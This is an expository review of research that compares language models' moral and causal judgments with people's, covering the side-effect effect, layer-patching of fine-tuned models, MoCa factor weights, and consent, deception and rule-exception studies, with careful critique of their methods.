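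The way people use the word "intentionally" may partly explain the effect. *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026) examined the word's 7,511 occurrences in a large collection of American English and found that fewer than 10% were in positive contexts. Writers even use it with verbs such as "murder" that already imply intention. Readers may therefore find "intentionally harmed" natural and "intentionally helped" odd, whatever they think about the chairman's state of mind. A system trained to predict text would learn this kind of pattern. If this were the whole explanation, though, the effect should appear in models with no other training.

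### Before and after fine-tuning

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested such models in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main experiment compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are small by current standards. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. A *fine-tuned* version has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

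The 80 scenarios came from Ngo and colleagues, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of participants in the human study, with the temperature drawn at random between 0.85 and 1.15 to vary the answers.

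Raimondi and colleagues averaged the ratings for the 40 harmful scenarios in each run, then averaged over the runs to get μ_neg. The beneficial scenarios gave μ_pos in the same way. The size of the effect is

Δ = μ_neg − μ_pos.

The human figures in the last row come from an earlier study by Zucchelli and colleagues, in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios.

| Respondent | Harmful side effect | Beneficial side effect | Δ |
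|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Models of other sizes gave similar results. Fine-tuning raised the effect from −0.05 to 1.70 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, from −0.09 to 3.08 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 0.39 to 6.07 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The effect seems to grow with size in the Gemma family, but it was slightly larger in the smallest Llama model than in the 8-billion-parameter one.

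In the three main models, fine-tuning raised the intentionality ratings for beneficial side effects as well as harmful ones, and the ratings for beneficial ones ended up well above people's. These models seem to treat any foreseen effect as fairly intentional and a bad one as more so. Only the largest Gemma model, which gave 9.83 for harm and 3.76 for benefit, came close to people's judgment that the chairman caused the harm intentionally but not the benefit.

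### How layer-patching works

To find where the effect arises, Raimondi and colleagues first compared hidden states. At each layer, they took the difference between the average state for the harmful scenarios and the average for the beneficial ones. This difference was small throughout the base models and much larger in the middle-to-late layers of the fine-tuned ones. A large difference doesn't by itself show a bias, because the two sets of scenarios describe different events, and a model has to tell killing from saving to answer sensibly. The difference would also grow if fine-tuning increased the magnitude of the hidden states.

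The main evidence comes from *layer-patching*, a kind of activation patching in which the replacement activity comes from another model instead of another text. For each layer l, the algorithm does the following:

1. Run a scenario through the base model and save its hidden states after layer l.
2. Put them in place of the fine-tuned model's hidden states at the same layer.
3. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers, from l + 1 to the last, produce the rating.
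4. Repeat for all 80 scenarios and compute Δ.

Patching the best layer for each model reduced the effect to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma. The researchers then ran further tests with the patch at layer 11, 15 or 19, depending on the model. They conclude that fine-tuning instills the bias in a small set of layers, and that patching one critical layer is enough to eliminate it.

"A single layer" understates the change. The hidden states after layer 15 contain the results of all the model's computation up to that point, so replacing them discards what fifteen fine-tuned layers computed. This creates a hybrid of the base model's first fifteen layers and the fine-tuned model's later ones. Patching at the last layer would make the hybrid almost entirely the base model, so the effect should shrink to roughly the base model's level regardless of where fine-tuning had put it. A drop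 at layer 15 shows that the later layers can't produce the effect from the base model's states, but not that the effect is stored at layer 15.

### A bias removed or a task broken

Layer-patching could also remove the effect by damaging the model's ability to answer. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, and when asked for a number, they may give one that has little to do with the story. Such a model would show no side-effect effect, but only because its answers barely depend on the story.

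The base models' ratings look a lot like random guesses. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 for both kinds of scenario. Its average over 40 scenarios would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for the three main base models. This comparison is rough, because answers in the same run share a temperature and may rise and fall together. However, Gemma's difference of 0.51 suggests that at least one base model responded slightly to the stories.

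The patched results add to the suspicion, because in all three models the effect after patching was smaller than in the base model that supplied the replacement states. If patching had passed on an unbiased way of judging, the effect should be close to the base model's own 0.24, 0.06 or 0.51. A difference of exactly zero would result if a model gave every scenario the same number. It could also be luck, since these are the lowest values from a search over all the layers. The average ratings after patching would help distinguish these explanations, but Raimondi and colleagues report only the differences.

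They checked for general damage with four standard tests, covering science questions, sentence completion, general knowledge and truthfulness. The patched models scored on average only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points below the fine-tuned ones, so patching did little damage to the abilities these tests measure. But base models also do well on these tests. The base Llama model answered 81.5% of the science questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for the fine-tuned version. So a model can do well on these tests and still be unable to rate intention on a scale.

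The averages also hide some large changes in individual scores. The patched Mistral model's truthfulness score fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, losing nearly three-quarters of the gain from fine-tuning, while its general knowledge score rose from 53.4% to 59.3%. The patch evidently undid much more of the fine-tuning than just the bias about side effects.

Scenarios with undisputed answers would be a better control. In one, Bill could release the gadget to kill babies, and in another he could be unaware that it was dangerous. A model that can do the task should give a rating near 10 for the first and near 0 for the second. If a patched model still did so but rated foreseen harms and foreseen benefits alike, the patch would have removed the side-effect effect and little else. If it gave every scenario about the same rating, the patch would have destroyed its ability to do the task. The same scenarios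 would show whether the base models can do the task, perhaps with a few worked examples in the prompt to teach them the scale.

Two further patches would help. The first would put the fine-tuned model's states into the base model, which should create the effect if those states carry it and the base model can use the scale. The second would make random changes of the same size. If these also brought the difference to zero, the result would not be specific to the base model's states.

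Until someone runs these controls, the evidence that fine-tuned models show the effect is much stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning creates it. Base models may have learned from text to associate "intentionally" with harm without being able to express that association as a number, so their low scores are poor evidence against the word-association explanation.

### Whether people are making a mistake

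Raimondi and colleagues call the effect a bias and present its removal as a repair. This assumes that the effect is an error, but philosophers and psychologists have argued since 2003 about whether it is one in people.

On the bias view, harm upsets people and makes them want to blame someone, so they exaggerate how intentional the act was. *The Dual Process model* calls it illogical to judge harmful side effects intentional, as people usually do, because the agent did not intend them. Some evidence links the effect to emotion. Ngo and colleagues found that the more negative people's emotional reaction, the more intentional they rated a harmful side effect. Emotion made no difference for beneficial side effects, which people rated as less intentional when they thought the behavior was rarer. Starita, Degni and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution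 in the Knobe effect*, studied patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe important for emotion. The patients could tell good side effects from bad ones but rated them as similarly intentional.

The evidence on emotion is mixed. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* concludes that morality does not influence judgments of intention through feelings. The patients' moral judgments had changed along with their emotional responses, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. If the effect were a mistake, careful thought should also reduce it. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) tested this for a parallel asymmetry in what people say an agent *knew*, using measures meant to reduce errors, such as showing the harm and help cases together. It presents its experiments as a challenge to the view that people are making a mistake.

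People may also say the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" without meaning it, simply to condemn him, because denying it can sound like excusing him. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by giving people another way to condemn him. In one study, 54 people first rated a statement that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment and deserved blame, and then a statement that he harmed it intentionally. None of them accepted the first and rejected the second.

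In another of their studies, 50 people rated several statements side by side. Half agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he did not harm it intentionally but did so knowingly and deserved blame. Sytsma and colleagues suggest that "intentionally" may have two senses. In the narrow sense, the agent has to want the effect or choose it as a means to something else. In the wide sense, the agent only has to cause the effect knowingly and deserve blame for it.

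Knobe's view is that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept, so people who call the harm intentional are using the word correctly. In a later version, developed with Dean Pettit, people compare the agent's attitude with the attitude they expect. They expect a decent chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment and at least somewhat keen to help it. An indifferent chairman is more accepting of the harm and less keen on the benefit than they expect, so they call the harm intentional but not the help. Children as young as four show the effect, according to *How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts*. This is consistent with the effect being part of a concept people acquire early, though young children can have biases too.

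Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that one explanation fits everyone, because some people don't show the effect and its strength differs between groups. That seems right, since the people who accepted both of Sytsma's statements are hard to explain if everyone shares a single concept and some misapply it.

### What removing the effect would do to a model

If the effect is a bias, then the chairman intended neither side effect, and a model should rate both low. Reducing the difference between the ratings, Δ, to zero is therefore not enough, because a patched model that rated both harm and benefit at 8 would also have a Δ of zero and be wrong about both. To correct the bias, an intervention would have to lower the ratings for the harmful side effect while keeping those for deliberate harm high.

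If morality is part of the concept, removing the effect makes the model worse at using the word "intentionally" as people ordinarily do. It might misunderstand someone who complains that a company "intentionally" polluted a river as a by-product of its work. It would also be worse at predicting how jurors will describe a defendant.

The two-senses view suggests changing the question instead of the model, by asking separately whether the chairman wanted the side effect and whether he foresaw it. He foresaw it but did not want it whether the environment gains or suffers, so in the Model Penal Code's terms he acted knowingly but not purposely. If a model's answer to either question changed between the two versions, the harm would be distorting its judgment of his mental state. People's judgments of what an agent knew show a parallel asymmetry, so their answers are not a safe standard for this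 test. A researcher who trains a probe for intention should likewise label the stories by what they state about the agent's desires and beliefs, because a probe trained on people's ratings of "intentional" may partly learn to detect harm.

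## Weights on causal and moral factors in vignette benchmarks

Norms can change people's judgments of causation, much as harm changes their judgments of intention. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy climbs on, although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break, even though Suzy's weight was also needed. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) calls this influence surprising because it reverses the familiar one, in which people condemn an act because it caused a death.

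A *factor* is a feature of a story that can change people's answers, such as Billy's rule-breaking. If a benchmark has enough stories with labeled factors, researchers can estimate how much each factor changes a model's answers and compare this *weight* with the weight in people's answers. The overall rate of agreement doesn't measure these weights, because two models can agree with people equally often while responding to different factors.

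### The stories in MoCa

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. The 144 causal stories are about whether a person or event caused an outcome, and the 62 moral stories are about whether an act was permissible. The moral stories resemble the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by diverting a runaway trolley toward fewer people. In one, the only way to stop a teenager from triggering a bomb is to kill him, and the bomb would kill him anyway.

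Two experts labeled the factors in the causal stories, while the labels for the moral stories came from the original papers.

| Stories | Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal structure | All the events were needed, or any one was enough |
| Causal | Event normality | The event was normal or abnormal |
| Causal | Norm type | A rule about what should happen, or a pattern in what usually happens |
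| Causal | Agent awareness | The agent knew or did not know that the act was abnormal |
| Causal | Action or omission | The agent did something or failed to do something |
| Causal | Time | The event happened early, late or at the same time as another |
| Moral | Causal role | The harm was a means to the good outcome or a side effect |
| Moral | Avoidability | Without the act, the harm would not have happened, or would have happened anyway |
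| Moral | Personal force | The agent caused the harm directly, as by pushing, or indirectly, as with a device |
| Moral | Beneficiary | The act benefits the agent or only other people |
| Moral | Point of intervention | The agent acts on the source of the danger or on the people harmed |

Nie and colleagues then collected new yes-or-no answers from 25 people for each story. They had tried to choose pairs of causal stories that produced significantly different judgments in the original experiments. The factors therefore probably matter more to people in these stories than they would in a random sample.

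### What an agreement score hides

A story's label is "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. Models' answers fall into the same three categories, according to the model's probability of answering "yes". The researchers could not get these probabilities from chat models, so they asked each one once per story and counted "not sure" as ambiguous.

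GPT-4 had the highest agreement with people, at 43.1% on the causal stories and 41.9% on the moral ones. These scores are now mostly of historical interest, and they are hard to interpret. Random guessing would score about 33%, but 29 of the 62 moral stories were ambiguous, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8% on the moral stories, better than GPT-4.

GPT-4 did better on the moral stories than this comparison suggests. Nie and colleagues also report the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" story higher than a randomly chosen "no" story, which leaves out the ambiguous stories. GPT-4 reached 0.74 on the moral stories and 0.61 on the causal ones, where random guessing would give 0.5. Its low agreement on the moral stories may partly reflect the format, since a chat model that never answers "not sure" can match at most 33 of the 62 labels.

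The labels are also uncertain. If 65% of the population would answer yes to a story, a sample of 25 people will split closely enough for it to be labeled ambiguous about 37% of the time. Even a model that predicted the true percentages exactly would get some labels wrong.

A prompt can raise agreement while making the judgments worse. In an automatic search for better prompts, "James is a consequentialist" raised an older OpenAI model's agreement on the moral stories from 32.3% to 40.4%. On the unambiguous stories, however, the model's score on the second measure fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly below chance, which means it could no longer separate the acts people accepted from those they rejected.

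### How to calculate a factor's weight

Nie and colleagues measure a factor's weight with the *average marginal component effect*. This is the average answer when a story has one value of the factor minus the average answer when it has the other. For factor j, it is

Δⱼ = (Σₖ Tⱼₖ Yₖ) / (Σₖ Tⱼₖ) − (Σₖ (1 − Tⱼₖ) Yₖ) / (Σₖ (1 − Tⱼₖ)).

Yₖ is the share of people who said yes to story k, or the model's probability of saying yes. Tⱼₖ is 1 if the story has the first value of the factor and 0 if it has the second, and the sums cover the stories labeled for that factor. (The formula as published also sums over the factors, which would give every factor the same weight, but the example beside it makes the intended calculation clear.)

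In the following made-up example, two models judge four moral stories, and each model responds to only one factor. The numbers are the probabilities that a model calls the act permissible.

| Story | Harm | Role of the harm | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inevitable | Side effect | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Inevitable | Means | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Avoidable | Side effect | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
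| 4 | Avoidable | Means | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For people, the weight of inevitability is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 − (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4, and the weight of the harm being a side effect is also 0.4. Model A has a weight of 1 for inevitability and 0 for side effect, and Model B has the reverse. Both models agree with people on three of the four stories, so they have the same agreement score even though they respond to different facts.

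The calculation is reliable here because every combination of the two factors appears once. If the benchmark contained only stories 1 and 4, Model A would get a weight of 1 for both factors, even though it ignores whether the harm is a means. The method comes from surveys in which researchers avoid this problem by combining features at random. MoCa's stories instead come from separate experiments. Nie and colleagues argue that drawing on many papers makes the combinations roughly random, but acknowledge that the estimates may be biased. The argument is weaker for the moral stories, which come from only four papers.

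### Where models and people differed

The table summarizes the clearest comparisons. ChatGPT here means the GPT-3.5 version, and text-davinci-003 is a slightly older OpenAI model.

| Feature of the story | Usual effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal event | More likely to count as the cause | Strongest in text-davinci-003, absent in small models |
| Broken rule, compared with a broken pattern | More likely to count as the cause | Similar in GPT-4 and Claude v1, reversed in text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT |
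| Inevitable harm | More permissible | Much stronger in ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 than in other models |
| Personal force | Less permissible | Same direction only in ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Harm as a side effect | More permissible | No clear effect in any model |
| Benefit to the agent | More permissible | Reversed in text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

An abnormal event raised the probability that people answered "yes" by about 25 percentage points. The model text-davinci-003 had the second-highest agreement with people on the causal stories, at 41.3%, but abnormal events affected its answers more strongly than people's, and broken rules affected them in the opposite direction. A developer who looked only at agreement would have missed both differences.

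The reversed preference about who benefits may come from fine-tuning on people's ratings, since people often want others to behave more selflessly than they do themselves. Nie and colleagues suggest this difference is desirable in a machine.

The result for personal force also depends on the test. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that language models were more sensitive than people to whether a dilemma had a personal framing. In MoCa, most models did not show the effect of personal force usually seen in people.

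The missing preference for side effects is weak evidence that the models ignored the distinction between means and side effects. With about 50 labeled stories and yes-or-no answers, a difference would have to be nearly 30 percentage points to stand out from chance. The models may also have failed to recognize the distinction. An older model, text-davinci-002, was given the relevant passage and asked to name the factor's value. It was right 57.9% of the time for means and side effects, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the more common value. For agent awareness, it was right 97.2% of the time.

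Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain some of their mismatched answers, ten on causal stories and ten on moral stories for each model. The smallest model misstated the facts in eight of its ten causal stories, while GPT-4 did not misstate them in any of its twenty stories. On the moral stories, the larger models seemed to follow fixed principles and usually preferred not to act, whatever the circumstances. If so, their low weights reflect a general reluctance to approve harm, though a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

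### When breaking a rule makes someone less of a cause

An average weight can also hide opposite effects of the same factor in different situations. Almeida and colleagues tested this with stories from a 2017 study by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe. In one, Suzy's boss tells her to come in at 9 a.m. and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive at 9, and a motion detector goes off.

If the detector needs two people to trigger it, people are more likely to say that Billy caused it to go off when he was breaking the rule than when he was allowed to be there. If one person is enough, the effect reverses. Icard and colleagues argue that this is because a broken rule makes people imagine what would have happened if Billy had obeyed it. Without him, a detector that needs two people would have stayed silent, so he seems crucial. Suzy would still have set off a detector that needs only one, so Billy seems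 not to matter.

The experiment used four such stories. When both people were necessary, all four models gave the rule-breaker a larger causal role, although Claude 2.1's effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The table shows the results when either person alone was enough. A positive effect (Cohen's d) means that the model gave the person a larger causal role when they broke the rule. The last column shows each model's correlation with average human ratings across all versions.

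| Model | Effect of breaking the rule | 95% confidence interval | Overall correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.20 | 0.58 to 1.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.08 to 1.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 | −0.33 | −0.91 to 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 | −1.44 to 0.19 | −0.01 |

GPT-4 matched people best overall but had the largest effect in the opposite direction to theirs. Claude 2.1's effect was in the same direction as people's, although its ratings had no overall correlation with theirs. The intervals for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 both include zero, so neither result shows that the model reproduced the human reversal.

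One possible explanation is that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro treated rule-breaking as a reason to call someone the cause. GPT-4 also responded to the causal structure, since rule-breaking had a larger effect on its judgments when both people were necessary for the outcome. But the effect did not reverse when either person was sufficient. Counting rule-breaking this way could distort moral verdicts, because judging causation is the first step in the path model of blame. The models might blame a trespasser for an outcome that would have happened anyway.

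MoCa's average weights could not reveal such a reversal. Suppose breaking a rule raises the probability of "yes" by 0.3 when both people are necessary and lowers it by 0.1 when either is enough. With equal numbers of each kind of story, the average weight is 0.1. A model that always raised the probability by 0.1 would have the same average weight but would be wrong about both kinds of story. Researchers have to calculate the weight separately for each causal structure to detect the difference.

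### Dilemmas built from causal templates

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) avoided MoCa's uneven combinations of factors by generating new stories from templates. Each template is a small causal diagram. If the harm is a means, the action causes the harm, which brings about the good outcome; if it is a side effect, the action causes both separately. Adding an outside cause of the harm makes it inevitable. The templates also vary whether the agent causes the harm or fails to stop someone else from causing it.

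GPT-4 filled in the details, and a program assembled them into 50 scenarios, each in all eight combinations, for 400 items in total. In one scenario, an architect can renovate a park, but residents will temporarily lose a place they love. In the version where the harm is inevitable, the city has ordered construction that would close the park anyway.

The researchers first asked 80 people to rate the harms and benefits separately, to check that mild harms came with modest benefits. They then used the mild versions of ten scenarios, because severe harm can overwhelm the other factors. A hundred new participants rated how permissible each act was and whether the agent intended the bad outcome.

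| Comparison | Difference in permissibility | Difference in intention |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means, compared with a side effect | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| Avoidable harm, compared with inevitable harm | −0.24 | 0.33 |

Both factors affected people's ratings as predicted, but the effects were small. The researchers also expected people to judge actions more harshly than omissions, but found no clear sign that they did. One reason may be that the omission in these stories is a failure to stop another person, who could take much of the blame.

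GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same overall pattern as people for means and avoidability. Their ratings of individual items correlated positively with people's, but less strongly for intention than for permissibility. Fränken and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to a lack of variation in the models' intention ratings, which were often neutral or the lowest possible. A model that avoids accusing people of bad intentions will appear to give intention-related factors little weight, even if it detects them.

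This result conflicts with MoCa, where GPT-4 showed no clear preference for side effects. The templates make the comparison cleaner, and with mild harms a model has less reason to reject every act. But the stories mark the distinction with phrases such as "as a means to", so GPT-4 may have responded to the wording.

The template for means does not always make the harm a means to the goal. A common test is whether the plan would still work if the harm did not occur. Noor has to close the park to renovate it, but the renovation would still work if no resident were disappointed. The disappointment is therefore closer to a side effect, even in the version that labels it a means. Such items would shrink the measured effect for both people and models. GPT-4 also had trouble with the distinction and could not reliably write both versions of a scenario in one response, so the researchers generated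 them separately and checked them.

The intention ratings may partly reflect disapproval, as with the chairman who harmed the environment. Avoidability changed them more than whether the harm was a means or a side effect did, although whether the city would have closed the park anyway has little to do with what Noor wanted. People also tended to rate an act as less permissible when they thought the agent intended the bad outcome.

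### Reruns and successors

Models released in 2024 and early 2025 did little better on the causal stories. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused 142 of MoCa's causal stories and told the models to answer "ambiguous" if they expected people to be split about evenly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45% correctly. It missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories, 24 of the 49 "no" stories and only 10 of the 48 "yes" stories. Without the ambiguous stories, its accuracy was 65%, and most of its mistakes were calling something a cause when people did not.

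One of these mistakes was on a story in which a student named Granger refuses to join classmates in cheating on an exam. Granger gets the last A, and the student ranked just below misses the grade needed for medical school. Most people said that Granger did not cause this, but Gemini's answer was that he did. Granger acted differently from his classmates but broke no rule, so the story separates the two types of norm in MoCa.

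Models with extended reasoning had no advantage on the wider task, which adds 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 54%, the same as GPT-4o. On an object-counting task, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o 6.5%. Longer reasoning helps when a problem has steps to check, but a model can't easily use it to work out how much weight people give to a broken rule.

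*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger successor, built from a related set of causal stories. Its 1,093 items are labeled for causal structure, norm violations and intention. On their own, the models scored between 55% and 65%. Four people who answered a sample of 100 items averaged about 66%. The correct answer is the one most people gave, and on some stories the majority was narrow, so most individuals miss some items. High scores are still possible, since the best person tested on the original stories matched every answer.

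The researchers then tried to help the models in stages. The table shows the accuracy of three models.

| Model | No help | After listing the factors | With a rule for combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

The models barely improved when asked to list the factors, but they did improve when given a rule for combining them. This suggests that they had more trouble weighing the facts than noticing them. However, Zhang and colleagues had used the same rule to check the answer key for the 930 items that GPT-4o wrote, and every item passed. The rule therefore gives the right answer on those items whenever the factors are right, so some of the improvement came from how the answer key was checked. Better evidence is that the rule also improved accuracy on the original stories, whose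 answers came from human experiments.

The rule may still misrepresent people's judgments. When two simultaneous events would each have been enough to cause the outcome, it picks the agent with greater responsibility, based on norm violations and intention. That appears to favor the rule-breaker in the cases where Icard and colleagues found that people do the opposite.

More recent work does not settle how current models weigh these factors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday causal reasoning and found that people and models tended to make mistakes on the same items. Accuracy also varied with seemingly arbitrary changes in context and framing, so a difference between the answers to two stories may not be due to the factor that researchers meant to change. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) uses the older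 causal stories with prompts that ask whether an event was normal and explain that people do not call every necessary factor a cause. Such prompts give the model part of the human weighting, so they are unsuitable for measuring the model's own weighting.

### Intent and knowledge in these benchmarks

MoCa's moral stories cannot show whether a model excuses accidents or condemns failed attempts, because in trolley-type dilemmas the agent knows what will happen and usually has a good aim. The factor closest to intent is whether the harm is a means to the agent's goal. An agent who needs the harm for a plan intends it in a way that an agent who merely foresees it does not. None of the factors covers a mistaken belief, like Grace's about the powder, or a threat, like the one that made Dan hit Omar.

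Agent awareness appears only among the causal factors, which concern whether someone caused an outcome. An example in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark shows how the agent's knowledge can affect that judgment. Janet, whose job is to oil the machines in a factory, forgets to oil one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks. According to the answer key, Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown, although oiling it was not her responsibility, because she knowingly let it happen. A model could weight agent awareness as people do and still fail to reduce Janet's blame for an honest lapse.

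The related set of stories also contains 46 questions that ask directly about intention, such as whether a man shot a deer intentionally. The models in Zhang and colleagues' pilot study answered 73 to 85% of these correctly, compared with 55 to 67% of the questions about causation. The researchers left the intention questions out of the larger benchmark. Its new label for intention combines whether the event was an agent's action, whether the agent knew what could happen, and whether the agent knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad result. This single label cannot be used to separate the weight given to what an agent knew from the weight given to what the agent wanted. Cushman's experiments found that these two factors affect people's judgments differently.

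## Self-defense, necessity, coercion and consent in model verdicts

Other experiments cover some of the circumstances that MoCa leaves out. Researchers have tested consent and necessity directly, but mostly in older models. Self-defense appears mainly in datasets of criminal cases, and coercion hardly appears.

### Who can give valid consent

Omar's agreement to box protects Dan only if it is valid. The usual view in philosophy, law and medical ethics is that valid consent must be autonomous. This could mean that people must actually think the choice through, or only that they must be able to. In 2022, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers tested which of these matters to ordinary people, using stories in which someone always agreed to medical treatment, sex or letting the police in. Almeida and colleagues report the average ratings, out of 7, of how valid the consent was.

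| How the person decided | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thought carefully and chose what suited them | 5.98 |
| Could have thought carefully but did not | 6.38 |
| Was incapable of thinking carefully | 4.78 |

People gave lower ratings when the person deciding lacked the ability to think carefully, but not when a capable person decided carelessly. The careless decision scored slightly higher than the careful one, but that difference is fragile. It was significant in the original analysis (p = 0.019) and narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold when Almeida and colleagues reanalyzed the data (p = 0.052).

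No model reproduced this pattern. Almeida and colleagues requested 200 responses from each of their four chatbots, but Claude 2.1 gave no valid answers about sex, so they left it out. The other three all rated the careless decision as less valid than the careful one. GPT-4 rated consent from an incapable person lower still, while Gemini Pro and Llama 2 made no significant distinction between someone who couldn't think carefully and someone who just didn't. (The published text credits Claude 2.1 with some of Gemini Pro's results, but its correlation table has the right name.)

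The models also differed in how readily they accepted consent overall. GPT-4's ratings averaged 6.18, compared with 5.70 for people, 4.20 for Gemini Pro and 2.22 for Llama 2. People gave their highest ratings to consent to sex (5.90) and their lowest to consent to a police search party at the door (5.23). Gemini Pro showed the reverse pattern (3.44 for sex and 4.66 for the police). Safety training on sexual content may explain both this reversal and Claude's missing answers.

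The models weren't obviously wrong, since their preference for careful decisions fits the usual expert view better than people's answers do. But their ratings are less reliable than people's. Each rating averages the answers to three questions meant to measure the same thing. On a measure of how well those answers agree, where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.74, GPT-4 0.63, Gemini Pro 0.53 and Llama 2 0.23. Llama 2's very low average rating may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats consent.

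The stories also don't test whether valid consent makes a harm acceptable, which is the question in Dan's case. A closer test would vary whether Omar had agreed to box and whether Dan hit him before or after the bell.

### Lies that prevent harm

Someone who breaks a rule to prevent something worse can plead *necessity*. Almeida and colleagues came close to testing this when they reran an experiment by Engelmann on deception. In one of its three stories, someone wants a woman in poor health to believe that her son is fine. The circumstances vary:

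- A doctor knows that the son has died and that his dying mother would want the truth, but is too busy to comfort her.
- A doctor knows that the son has died and that his mother will die within the hour, and wants her to go peacefully.
- A woman is recovering from a heart attack, and the slightest upset would kill her. Her sister knows that the son has broken his leg.

Engelmann expected people to call these deceptions forbidden, permissible and obligatory, respectively, and most did. In the table, 0 means "forbidden", 1 means "permissible" and 2 means "obligatory", and each score is the average of the published figures for the three stories. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 are missing because they mostly wrote essays instead of choosing an answer.

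| Expected answer | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Permissible | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Obligatory | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.40 |

GPT-4's averages for the nine versions correlated with people's at 0.96, and Gemini Pro's at 0.82. A program that always gave the expected answer would reach 0.99, so GPT-4's correlation mostly shows that it sorted the versions into the right order. GPT-4's answers were also more uniform than people's, since it gave the expected answer every time in the forbidden and permissible versions.

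In the obligatory versions of two of the three stories, GPT-4 was less likely than people to say that someone ought to deceive. Almeida and colleagues think OpenAI may have deliberately trained it to answer this way. Gemini Pro differed from people more on the forbidden versions. In one story, it rated the lie at 0.89, close to permissible, while people rated it at 0.35.

These results show that the models' verdicts on lying depended on the circumstances, but not which circumstances mattered. The stories of the busy doctor and the worried sister differ in the liar, the bad news, the motive and the danger to the patient. To isolate necessity, a researcher could keep the sister and the broken leg and change only whether upsetting the patient would be dangerous.

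### Exceptions to everyday rules

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) varied circumstances more systematically in *When to Make Exceptions*. They assembled 148 vignettes about when someone may break one of three rules: no cutting in line, no damaging other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. They invented the pool rule so that neither people nor models could rely on familiar exceptions. The table gives some of the human answers.

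| Rule | Circumstance | People who allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | A traveler's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| Lines | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| Property | A stranger offers Hank $100 to break all of a neighbor's windows | 3% |
| Property | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by the neighbor's daughter | 87% |
| Pool | The rule protects art from splashes, and a small child makes a quiet but big splash | 32% |
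| Pool | The rule protects other children from noise, and a bee is attacking the child | 70% |

People's answers seem to depend on whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule, and on who gains or loses and by how much. The small child's jump is harmless if the rule is meant to prevent noise, but not if it is meant to prevent splashes. Jin and colleagues wrote a prompt that takes a model through this reasoning step by step, and it outperformed seven existing models by 6.2 points on a standard accuracy score (F1). They suggest that a system may need to model human reasoning to match people's flexibility. A simpler explanation could also fit the result, which is that models in 2022 could identify the facts of each story but couldn't weigh them as well without such a prompt. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

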